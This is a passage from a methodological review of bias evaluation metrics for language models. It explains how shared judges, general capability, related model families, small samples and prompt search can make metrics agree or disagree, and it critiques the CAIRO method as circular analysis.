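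Cautious answers, like the refusals in the earlier example, can improve a model's score on one metric and worsen it on another. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared five models on BBQ, on ratings by a judge model and on differences in sentiment, using the same nationalities for all three. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ but second on the judge's ratings and third on sentiment. It often said a question couldn't be answered, even when the text described a British guest as rude and the question asked who was rude. BBQ counts that answer as an error, while the other two methods tend to reward caution. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL came first on the judge's ratings and last on sentiment. Five models are too few to show how common such reversals are.

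### The same stereotypes in different tasks

Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, used two different tasks to test models for the same stereotypes, which LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. Their token-probability metric works like CrowS-Pairs. For the entailment metric, they trained each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested whether it favored stereotyped inferences. For example, they tested whether the model was more likely to infer "James is a danger to children" from "James is queer" than from "James is heterosexual". On both metrics, a score of 50% means no preference.

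The team tested nine small models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, along with versions trained further to reduce bias. After training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community, all nine models had lower token-probability scores, but three had higher entailment scores. GPT-2 Medium's token-probability score fell from 55.8% to 38.7%, while its entailment score rose from 59.9% to 72.4%.

Felkner and colleagues also converted the entailment results into a bias score in eight different ways. One formula compares the two inferences, while another counts how often the probability of the harmful inference exceeds 50%. Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, none of the eight scores shared more than 32.8% of its variance with the token-probability score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. The eight scores often disagreed with each other too, with only five of the 28 pairs sharing more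 than half of their variance. All eight use the same model outputs, so their disagreement with each other must come from the formulas. The disagreement between the two tasks is harder to interpret, because the models needed additional training for the entailment task and the team trained each model only once.

Other researchers distinguish explicit bias, which a model expresses when asked directly, from implicit bias, which appears in indirect tasks. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports mild stereotyping on explicit tests and strong stereotyping on implicit ones in the same models. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) found a similar gap using more than 2,400 pairs of sentences about gender, ethnicity and caste in Nepal. Seven models rated how strongly they agreed with each sentence, and they preferred the stereotypical one in 36% to 43% of pairs. Given the first six words of stereotypical sentences,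 the models wrote continuations that Pandey and Chhetri classified as stereotypical in 74% to 75.5% of cases. The correlation between the two measures was weak and often negative.

This correlation seems to compare individual stereotypes rather than models, so it is weak evidence of whether the measures would rank models alike. The completion measure compares the words in a continuation with those in the original sentences, but shared words are a poor guide to meaning. The stated rule counts a continuation as stereotypical only if its similarity to the stereotypical sentence exceeds 0.7. If 74% of continuations had met that rule, the average similarity would have been at least 0.52. The reported average is about 0.22, so the published rates must come from some other rule.

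Explicit and implicit measures can agree. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven models associate a Dutch street language with people from migrant backgrounds. In the implicit test, the models matched 75 street-language words and their standard Dutch equivalents to typical names. In the explicit test, they rated the association directly. Each model answered under three conditions, once without further instructions, once as a speaker of the street language and once as a non-speaker. Across the combinations of model and condition, the two measures correlated at 0.58, or at 0.67 when the implicit test named the language varieties and ethnic groups.

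The instruction to answer as a speaker lowered both kinds of score, so it may have contributed to these correlations. But it cannot explain all of the agreement, because averaging each model's scores over the three conditions gives an even higher correlation of 0.82. The agreement was probably strong partly because both tests addressed one narrow association and the models differed widely, with implicit scores from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For human participants, whose implicit test used reaction times, the correlation was only 0.19.

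Agreement between very similar metrics is less informative. *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models* (Hosseinpour) compared metrics on seven models and found strong rank agreement mainly between closely related measures of error gaps in a toxicity classifier.

### How much do scores change when only the wording changes?

Researchers need to know how much a score can change for irrelevant reasons before they interpret a difference between two models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the order of the answer options in questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a consistent answer to just 19% of the questions on one questionnaire. Changing the punctuation at the end of a question had much less effect.

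Kumar measured how much rewording test items changes the bias scores of ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The 362 English items test whether a model gives a higher probability to a stereotypical or a counter-stereotypical continuation. Kumar reworded them by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. This typically changed a model's average score by 0.008. That is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ten models' averages all lay between 0.521 and 0.552. Six of them lay between 0.533 and 0.539, so the differences among those six are smaller than the typical effect of rewording. The effect on rankings is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because part of the change affects all models alike.

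Individual items were much less stable than the averages. An item's original and reworded scores correlated at only 0.48. Models preferred the same continuation in 65% to 74% of cases, compared with the 50% to 53% expected by chance.

Translating the items into another language had a larger effect than rewording them. Average scores fell in all 70 combinations of model and language, but this does not necessarily mean the models were less biased, because the scores for individual items mostly stayed as far from neutral as they had been in English. Where a model had clearly preferred the stereotype in English, translation produced a clear preference for the opposite in 23% of cases, compared with 15% for rewording. As with the signed averages above, preferences in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

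The correlation between an item's English and translated scores was only 0.23, and 0.27 when Kumar kept just the translations judged faithful. Noise in the translated items does not explain this alone, because rewording items within Hindi and Spanish gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, although these rewordings stayed closer to the originals. Two language versions of one test can therefore measure partly different things, so averaging them would not necessarily produce a better measure of a single bias.

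Longer tests would reduce the random error. Guey and colleagues estimate that, for models as similar as those in their study, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 248 items for Marked Personas instead of 40, about 1,000 for BiasLab instead of 32, and 38 for Hiring instead of 12. These estimates depend on very uncertain reliabilities. For example, if Hiring's true reliability were 0.2, it would need 192 items. Kumar calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 in one model's average requires about 850 items. By the same formula, a test with 40 items could reliably detect only a change of about 0.09, which is three times the range of the ten models' English averages.

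### Detection, direction and ranking

Metrics can detect bias even when they correlate weakly with each other. The greater risk is a false alarm. If each of ten independent metrics has a 5% chance of indicating bias in an unbiased model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do so. An auditor who uses many metrics should therefore correct for the number of metrics rather than average the scores, which would let opposite biases cancel out.

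The direction of the bias depends on the task, so it makes sense to report each test format separately. A company that wants a model to choose between job applicants should pay most attention to tests of such choices, while a publisher that generates stories should look at tests where the model writes free descriptions. A single average would mislead both if the model favours women in one task and men in the other.

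Adding more metrics does not always improve a ranking. Suppose the eight metrics in the gender study measure one general lean, with the reliabilities in the table and no shared errors. The average of their standardized signed scores would have a reliability of about 0.53, slightly less than that of WinoBias alone, because three of the eight contribute only noise. The average of only WinoBias, Hiring and Marked Personas would have a reliability of about 0.75. Even that score would rank models by how far they lean towards men, so the model with the lowest score might strongly favour women. To find the model that treats men and women most equally, someone would first have to decide which format's zero point to use.

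## What besides bias can make metrics agree?

Bias metrics can agree because they share a format, scorer or test items, or because more capable models do better on all of them. Desai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks (sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers). Their results suggest that a bias benchmark's design can affect how it ranks models more than the kind of bias it covers does.

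### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Seventeen of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and reading comprehension, and 39 concern safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The team looked up what each benchmark's developers wanted to measure and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They then dropped eight that ranked the models unreliably, either because the best model scored barely higher than the median one or because scores depended on whether models formatted their answers as expected. They calculated Spearman's correlation across the models for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

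Benchmarks of the same ability usually agreed on which models were best. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same safety topic was 0.29 lower, and correlations between bias benchmarks were often close to zero or negative.

Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race scores from one benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average between different benchmarks was at most 0.28. If the scores reflected gender bias and race bias, BBQ's gender score should instead agree better with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score. A model that is prejudiced in general would also have similar gender and race scores, but that should raise the correlations between benchmarks too. In a multitrait-multimethod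 matrix, stronger agreement within a benchmark than between benchmarks is a sign that the method matters more than the construct.

Scoring format also mattered. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a construct label and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text compared with an answer key, and free text rated by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When the regression distinguished only between judge-model ratings and all other formats, the coefficients were 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared label.

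The figure of 0.526 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judge models scored nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so only the tenth refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test, can help separate the effect of judge scoring from that of refusal. It ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, but that could be due to the format or to the reasoning such questions require. The other nine used five judge models between them, so the result does not show that one judge's errors caused the agreement.

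Some benchmarks may measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 in average absolute correlation (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The earlier question about Maria and John at the gym illustrates why. The benchmark on whether a described person earns more than $50,000 correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. Its correlation with knowledge was negative, so models with higher knowledge scores tended to look less fair. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may use learned information about income differences between groups.

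The team stresses that weak correlations do not prove that bias benchmarks are badly made, because two benchmarks labelled "bias" may measure different things and some safety constructs may be formative, like the Apgar score. The team also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably contributed to many of the correlations. The main results held for older and newer models separately. For example, the difference between same-benchmark and same-bias correlations was 0.72 overall, 0.66 for models released before October 2024, and 0.78 for later ones.

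### General capability

To get a good score on a bias test, a model usually has to understand the question, follow formatting instructions and notice when information is missing. More capable models do all of this better, so they can look less biased on several metrics at once even if their attitudes to groups are no different.

Capability is a likely common cause because it affects so many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks follow such a factor. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability benchmarks and combined them into a capability score, the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which captured about 71% of the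 variance. They then correlated the capability score with scores on safety benchmarks, including the bias benchmarks below. A positive correlation means that more capable models look less biased.

| Bias benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| BBQ, questions with the answer in the text | 0.77 |
| Winogender | 0.76 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| BBQ, questions that lack the necessary information | −0.37 |

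If capability is all that two metrics have in common, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For Winogender and the BBQ questions with the answer in the text, the product is 0.76 × 0.77, or about 0.58, which a researcher could easily mistake for agreement about bias. For the two halves of BBQ, it is about −0.28, so capability can also make bias metrics disagree. For CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval, it is only about 0.10, so a high correlation between them would need another explanation. These figures come from 2024 models, and the relation between capability and bias scores may have changed since.

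A partial correlation removes the influence of capability. If A and B are the metrics and C is a capability score, it is

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC)/√[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)],

where r is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.77 and 0.76 with capability. Their partial correlation is only 0.28.

The capability score should come from ability benchmarks alone. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component of all the benchmarks together, but if many of those are bias benchmarks, that component may include some of the bias the researcher wants to keep. Adjusting for an imprecise capability score, on the other hand, leaves some of capability's influence in place.

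A low partial correlation is also ambiguous. If the developers of the most capable models also do the most to reduce bias, more capable models really are less biased, and controlling for capability removes part of the real agreement between the metrics. So it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without the adjustment.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between scores for cultural sensitivity and scores on a test of general knowledge, across 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages. Subtracting each model's and each language's average reduced the correlation to 0.23. Most of the original correlation came from some models and languages scoring higher on both tests overall.

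### Shared scorers and judges that err together

A shared scorer, such as the toxicity classifier in the study by Zayed and colleagues, distorts comparisons between groups only if its errors differ between them. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of slang but a model uses slang equally often about all groups, the errors cancel out. But if the model uses more slang about young people than about old people, it will look biased against the young on every metric that uses this classifier.

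Using a different judge model for each metric solves only part of the problem, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

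Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to a fairness test. They compared each model's ratings with human ratings, and the differences correlated at about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because one odd human rating shifts the differences for all models in the same direction.

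Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters, who also miss some of the same surprises, is 0.1 to 0.3.

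These errors can also be in the same direction, in which case averaging the metrics into one score doesn't cancel them out. The nine judges Kohli tested were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. About half of the wrong answers on these 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole set.

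Choosing judges from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Lowering each judge's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it more, to 6.8%.

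Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of this size when they read the verdicts of 15 models from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). An accurate judge can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

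Judges can also favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. In their data, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges generally give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a preference linked to model family in all four families it tested. Two fairness metrics that use the same judge could both favour models related to it, which would make the metrics rank models more similarly.

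Agreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by people and by three judge models. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, chance could explain much of this difference. The verbosity ratings gave a clearer sign of systematic error, because the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44.

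Researchers can check for scorer effects by saving the models' outputs and rescoring them with a different judge for each metric. If the metrics correlate much less than when one judge scores both, the shared judge contributed to their agreement. The drop in correlation probably understates that contribution, since different judges make some of the same errors.

The wording of the scoring instruction can also affect whether metrics agree. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends scoring the same outputs with differently worded instructions, and warns that even three versions give only an imprecise estimate of the wording's effect. Repeating a single instruction doesn't reveal this effect, because any error caused by its wording stays the same in every run.

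Human ratings of a sample of outputs are a stronger check, if the raters do not share the judges' biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate whether a reference set shares errors with the judges. But all the real panels in the study failed the preliminary test of the method's assumptions, so the method is not yet usable in practice.

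Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no human ratings. They ask each judge model about two statements, exactly one of which is true. For a fairness metric, these might be "text A is more hostile than text B" and "text B is more hostile than text A", asked separately. If two judges accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses errors when both judges reject the true statement and accept the false one, so passing it does not rule out a shared error.

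### Templates and flawed items

Metrics can also share sentence templates or test items, along with any flaws in them. Blodgett and colleagues published an inventory of pitfalls in fairness datasets in 2021, and Desai and colleagues cite it when they caution that there may be no single, coherent concept of "gender bias".

Desai and colleagues excluded several benchmarks, including a reasoning test called bAbI, which has a flaw that can distort a ranking. The instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" got no credit, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52 items.

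An item that every model fails lowers all scores equally, so it doesn't change the correlations. A flawed item changes them only if it affects some models more than others. In this case, a model could gain points only by ignoring the one-word limit. If two bias metrics contained such items, models that disobey instructions would score higher on both, which would make the metrics' rankings more alike.

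Researchers can find such flaws with little effort by reading the items that almost all models get wrong. To test whether shared templates contribute to the agreement, they can rewrite one metric's items with new templates, keep the same stereotypes, and recalculate the correlation. A large drop would mean that the old wording had produced part of the agreement.

### Related models

Models from one family tend to have similar scores, so a panel with many related models can make unrelated metrics appear to agree. In an extreme case, a panel of ten models consists of five near-copies of one model and five of another. Plotting one metric against another then gives two tight clusters, and a line through two clusters fits almost perfectly. On this panel, two unrelated metrics would have a Pearson correlation close to 1 about half the time and close to −1 the other half.

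The effect is smaller on a real panel but still important. The correlation between two unrelated metrics across n independent models has a variance of about 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten models. If scores within a model family correlate at 0.8 on both metrics, each pair of related models adds about 2 × 0.8 × 0.8/10², or 0.013. The panel of Zayed and colleagues has six such pairs, three among the OPT models and three among the Pythia models. If the other four models are unrelated, the variance is about 0.18, as it would be with fewer than six independent models.

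Names and companies do not always show which models are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. For such cases, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of relatedness that needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts.

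The usual remedy is to resample whole families, as Desai and colleagues did. The researcher draws families at random with replacement, includes all the models in each, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families are in the panel. Leaving out one family at a time is a simpler way to check whether the result depends on a single developer. Neither method works well with only a handful of families. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from very few independent models as describing only those models.

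### Gaps in small groups

As in the audit by Guey and colleagues, random error alone produces an apparent bias when a metric ignores its direction. Suppose a hiring tool accepts half of the qualified applicants in both groups, and the test set contains 50 of them from each. Each group's measured rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/50, or 0.005, so the gap has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap with its sign is zero on average, but its absolute value has an average of

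0.1 × √(2/π) = 0.08.

If a tool treats two groups the same and the true rate in each is 0.5, the expected absolute gap between their measured rates is about 8 percentage points with 50 people per group and 2.5 points with 500. Groups this small inflate every absolute gap in this way, whether it compares selection rates or error rates.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects all the common ways of summarizing differences between several groups, such as the distance between the highest and lowest. For the variance between groups, the average inflation has a simple form:

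expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the sampling variance, and make a further correction when they calculate intervals by resampling. They tried this on a classifier that predicts incomes from census data. Its true-positive rate appeared to differ reliably between racial groups and between age groups until they applied the corrections, after which the intervals included zero.

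If all models take the same test, the inflation raises their scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the correlation between metrics. It becomes a shared error when the number of usable answers differs between models, for example because some refuse more often. Suppose half of the models give 50 usable answers per group and the other half give 500. No model is biased, all true rates are 0.5, and the random errors of two metrics are independent. The signed gaps on the two metrics would then be uncorrelated, but the absolute gaps would correlate at 0.27, because the models with fewer answers tend to have larger gaps on both.

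Metrics calculated from the same answers can also agree because one chance mistake affects several of them. If a tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman, both the selection-rate gap and the true-positive gap change. Calculating one metric on half of the applicants and the other on the remaining half prevents this, but each metric then has more random error.

Very small groups cause further problems. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that the distribution of possible scores changes in irregular jumps as a small group grows, and that some metrics can be undefined, such as the true-positive rate for a group with no qualified members. They propose comparing a small group's score with the range of scores that a reference group's error rates would produce in a sample of the same size.

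### How to check a correlation for shared error

Suppose a researcher has two free-text metrics of gender bias that correlate at 0.75 across 40 models from 20 families. One judge model scores both. The researcher could check this agreement as follows:

1. **Prepare the data.** Remove flawed items, give the two metrics different templates, keep the signs of the gaps, and use the same number of answers from every model. Suppose the correlation is still 0.75.
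2. **Vary the scorer.** Score the saved outputs again, with a different judge for each metric. If the correlation falls to 0.60, the common judge accounted for at least some of the agreement.
3. **Cross constructs with formats.** Make a race version of each metric. If gender bias on one metric correlates with race bias on the other at 0.40, only the remaining 0.20 of the 0.60 is specific to gender. A multiple-choice version of both would show whether this difference also appears outside free text.
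4. **Partial out capability.** Suppose all the scores correlate at −0.50 with a capability score, so that more capable models look less biased. The partial correlation between the two gender metrics is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and the one between gender and race is 0.20. The metrics still agree better about gender than about bias in general.
5. **Resample by model family.** Repeat the calculations on random draws of whole families. If the 40 models were independent, the 95% interval around 0.47 would run from about 0.18 to 0.68. If models in the same family are nearly identical, the panel is worth only 20 models, and the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.76.

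The interval for the difference between 0.47 and 0.20 could easily include zero. Adding more sizes of the same models would hardly narrow it, so the researcher would need models from new families.

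## Can metrics be adjusted until they agree?

When two metrics of the same bias disagree, a researcher can try changing them until they agree. Zayed and colleagues did this with prompt-based metrics. With the original prompts, two metrics of gender bias correlated at 0.30 across ten language models, and two metrics of religious bias at 0.18. With prompts selected by the team's method, CAIRO, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.98. But CAIRO selects the prompts that make this correlation as high as possible, and the team calculated the final figures on the same ten models. High correlations were therefore likely whether or not the metrics had become more accurate.

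### Six reasons for low correlation

Zayed and colleagues give six reasons why prompt-based metrics disagree. Some add error to a score, while others change what the score measures.

| Reason | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | active or passive voice | mostly random error |
| Wording | "the capital of the U.S." or "the capital of America" | mostly random error |
| Source of the prompts | text that resembles one model's training data | persistent error |
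| Way of quantifying bias | toxicity or hurtful words | the construct, and the scorer's errors |
| Content of the prompts | provocative or neutral openings | the construct |
| Groups covered | actors and actresses, or transgender people | the construct |

If two wordings mean the same thing, a difference between their scores is error, and averaging over many wordings should remove most of it. Error from the source of the prompts is harder to remove. If a source resembles the model's training data, the model may respond differently to every prompt from it. Adding prompts from the same source doesn't help, but averaging over several sources might.

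The last three reasons are different because both metrics can be right. BOLD's gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias covers binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people. A model could treat actors and actresses alike and still generate hostile text about transgender people. Similarly, HONEST's prompts may provoke hurtful completions where BOLD's do not, and a model can be fair in ordinary text but not in response to provocative prompts. In these cases, someone has to decide which construct to measure.

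### How CAIRO works

CAIRO deals mainly with the first three reasons. For the fourth, the team scored all the metrics with one toxicity classifier, so the correlations of 0.30 and 0.18 already come from metrics with a common scorer. The method then has four steps:

1. **Paraphrase.** ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each write five paraphrases of the original prompts, which gives 15 new versions.
2. **Combine.** The researcher forms every possible combination of a given number of paraphrases. Each combination also includes the original prompts.
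3. **Score.** Each combination gives every one of the ten models a bias score.
4. **Select.** The researcher pairs each combination for one metric with each combination for the other, calculates Pearson's correlation across the ten models, and keeps the pair with the highest value.

The number of pairs grows quickly. There are 3,003 ways to choose five paraphrases out of 15, so two metrics give about 9 million pairs of subsets at that size alone. The algorithm also runs separately for each pair of metrics. The HolisticBias prompts that agree best with HONEST may differ from those that agree best with BOLD, so CAIRO does not necessarily produce one improved version of HolisticBias.

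The original prompt wording was just one of many possible choices, and scores change a lot with the wording. Zayed and colleagues therefore propose varying the wording to find "a common pattern across metrics" that appears only with certain combinations of prompts. They take the higher correlation between the metrics as a sign that the metrics measure something relevant.

Selecting prompts with CAIRO changed which models looked most biased. With the original prompts, BOLD and HolisticBias disagreed about which model had the most religious bias. With the selected prompts, both ranked OPT 1.3B first. But only two models were among the five most biased both before and after the selection. Two random lists of five models out of ten would share 2.5 on average, so the overlap is no better than chance. At least one of the two sets of prompts therefore measures religious bias poorly.

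### What a search does to a correlation

If a researcher tries enough pairs on a small panel, some pairs of unrelated scores will correlate strongly. The table shows the typical highest correlation when the pairs are independent, the true correlation is zero and the scores are normally distributed.

| Pairs tried | Highest correlation, 10 models | Highest correlation, 53 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
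| 100 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With ten models, the best of 1,000 independent pairs of unrelated scores typically correlates at about 0.86. This shows how chance can produce high agreement, but it does not estimate how much of CAIRO's result is chance, because CAIRO's combinations are not independent. They all contain the original prompts, and any two combinations of ten paraphrases out of 15 share at least five. Millions of overlapping pairs may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The example also assumes unrelated scores, whereas both of CAIRO's original correlations were above zero, although with ten models neither was distinguishable from zero.

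Ten models are also few relative to the number of paraphrases. If a researcher could give each paraphrase any weight, including a negative one, the weighted score could normally match any ten numbers exactly, just as a regression with more predictors than data points fits perfectly. CAIRO has much less freedom because it can only include or leave out each paraphrase, but it still chooses among 15 paraphrases for each metric to fit ten data points.

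Statisticians call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to define variables and then to test them, which distorts the test. Using data twice is not always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a narrower rule from Kriegeskorte and colleagues that reuse invalidates a test if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion when there is no real effect. CAIRO uses the same number as both the test statistic and the selection criterion.

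The reported p-values, 0.0009 for gender and 0.00006 for religion, apply to a single pair of metrics whose prompts were fixed in advance, so they don't account for the search. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of independent attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the values would be 0.9 and 0.06, and neither would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. This correction is too strict for overlapping combinations, but finding the right one requires the scores for each paraphrase.

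Brain-imaging researchers had a similar dispute. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* recounts that Vul and colleagues found published correlations between personality and brain activity "puzzlingly high", given how unreliable both measurements were. Researchers had selected small brain regions because they passed a statistical threshold, then reanalysed the same data from those regions.

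The 0.98 correlation for religion is puzzling in the same way. By the attenuation formula, two metrics can be expected to correlate at 0.98 only if the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.96. If scores were that consistent across sets of paraphrases, the researcher's choice of paraphrases would hardly matter, but it mattered a great deal.

### Evidence from the average and from the failures

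Zayed and colleagues also report the average correlation over all combinations of each size. The best correlation rose as they added prompts, but the average did not. They conclude that using all the combinations isn't a workable alternative to selecting the best one.

The flat average also suggests that random error is not the main cause of the disagreement. Suppose the two gender metrics measured exactly the same thing and correlated at 0.30 only because of random effects of wording. Each would then have a reliability of 0.30. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging six wordings would raise the reliability, and with it the expected correlation, to 0.72. Averaging all 16 versions, without any selection, would raise it to 0.87. No such increase occurred, so the metrics probably disagree mostly because of things that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as the content of the prompts.

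Two explanations remain for the high correlation of the selected combinations. Some paraphrases may be better at revealing bias, in which case averaging them with worse ones would hide their advantage. Or the selected paraphrases may happen to produce similar scores on these ten models. Both explanations predict the same results for the original ten models, but different results for new ones.

CAIRO did not produce a high correlation between HolisticBias and BOLD for gender or race. These failures are some of the best evidence that it does more than exploit chance, because if a large search could always create agreement across ten models, it should have done so here too. But a search is less able to create agreement when scores vary less between paraphrases or when the original correlation is lower, so the evidence is not conclusive.

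Zayed and colleagues attribute both failures to a lack of overlap between the lists of groups. This explanation is convincing for gender but not for race, because BOLD's racial groups (Asian, Black, white and Latino people) all have counterparts in HolisticBias. HolisticBias and HONEST also reached 0.90 on gender, although "queer" is the only label in both lists. Overlap therefore does not reliably predict where CAIRO succeeds.

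### Agreement about the wrong thing

Even agreement that holds on new models could come from something other than bias, such as errors in the shared toxicity classifier. It could also come from random differences between individual continuations. The formula ignores the sign of each group's distance from the average before averaging over prompts, so these differences count as bias instead of canceling out.

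Consider two models that treat men and women exactly alike. One writes a toxic continuation 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time, whichever group the prompt mentions. Let a toxic text score 1 and any other text 0. When only one of a prompt's two continuations is toxic, the average is 0.5 and both groups are 0.5 away from it, so the prompt adds 1 to the total. When both or neither are toxic, it adds 0. The expected bias scores are

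- first model: 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18
- second model: 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.04

The first model looks more than four times as biased as the second, although neither is biased. Using more prompts would make these figures more precise but no closer to zero. General toxicity could therefore push every metric that uses this formula in the same direction. This effect was evidently too weak to make the original metrics agree, but a search for agreement would favour any prompts on which it is stronger.

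Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that correlated metrics could measure the wrong proxy, and this is one way that could happen. They also note that the same search could find prompts that maximize toxic output instead of correlation. The method selects for whatever quantity a researcher chooses, so selecting for correlation does not mean selecting for accuracy.

### What would make the agreement informative

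The most direct test is to run the selected prompts on new models from families that were not used in the selection. If the two gender metrics still correlated at 0.90 on 20 unrelated new models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.76 to 0.96, which excludes the original 0.30. If the correlation fell back to 0.30, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.66, which excludes 0.90. Twenty new models would therefore be enough to show whether most of the improvement was real.

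Researchers can also measure the effect of the search with existing data. They can shuffle the models' names on one metric, keeping each model's scores for all the paraphrases together, then repeat the entire search and record the highest correlation. Shuffling removes any real connection between the metrics but keeps the overlap between combinations. If 200 out of 1,000 shuffles produced a correlation of 0.90 or more, the corrected p-value would be about 0.2. The test would still be somewhat too optimistic if some of the models were related.

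Another useful check would be to apply CAIRO across different constructs, such as HolisticBias's gender prompts and BOLD's religion prompts, and select for the highest correlation between them. If that correlation also reached 0.90, the agreement between two gender metrics would be weak evidence that they measure gender bias in particular. The agreement might reflect general toxicity, a general tendency to treat groups differently, or the search itself.

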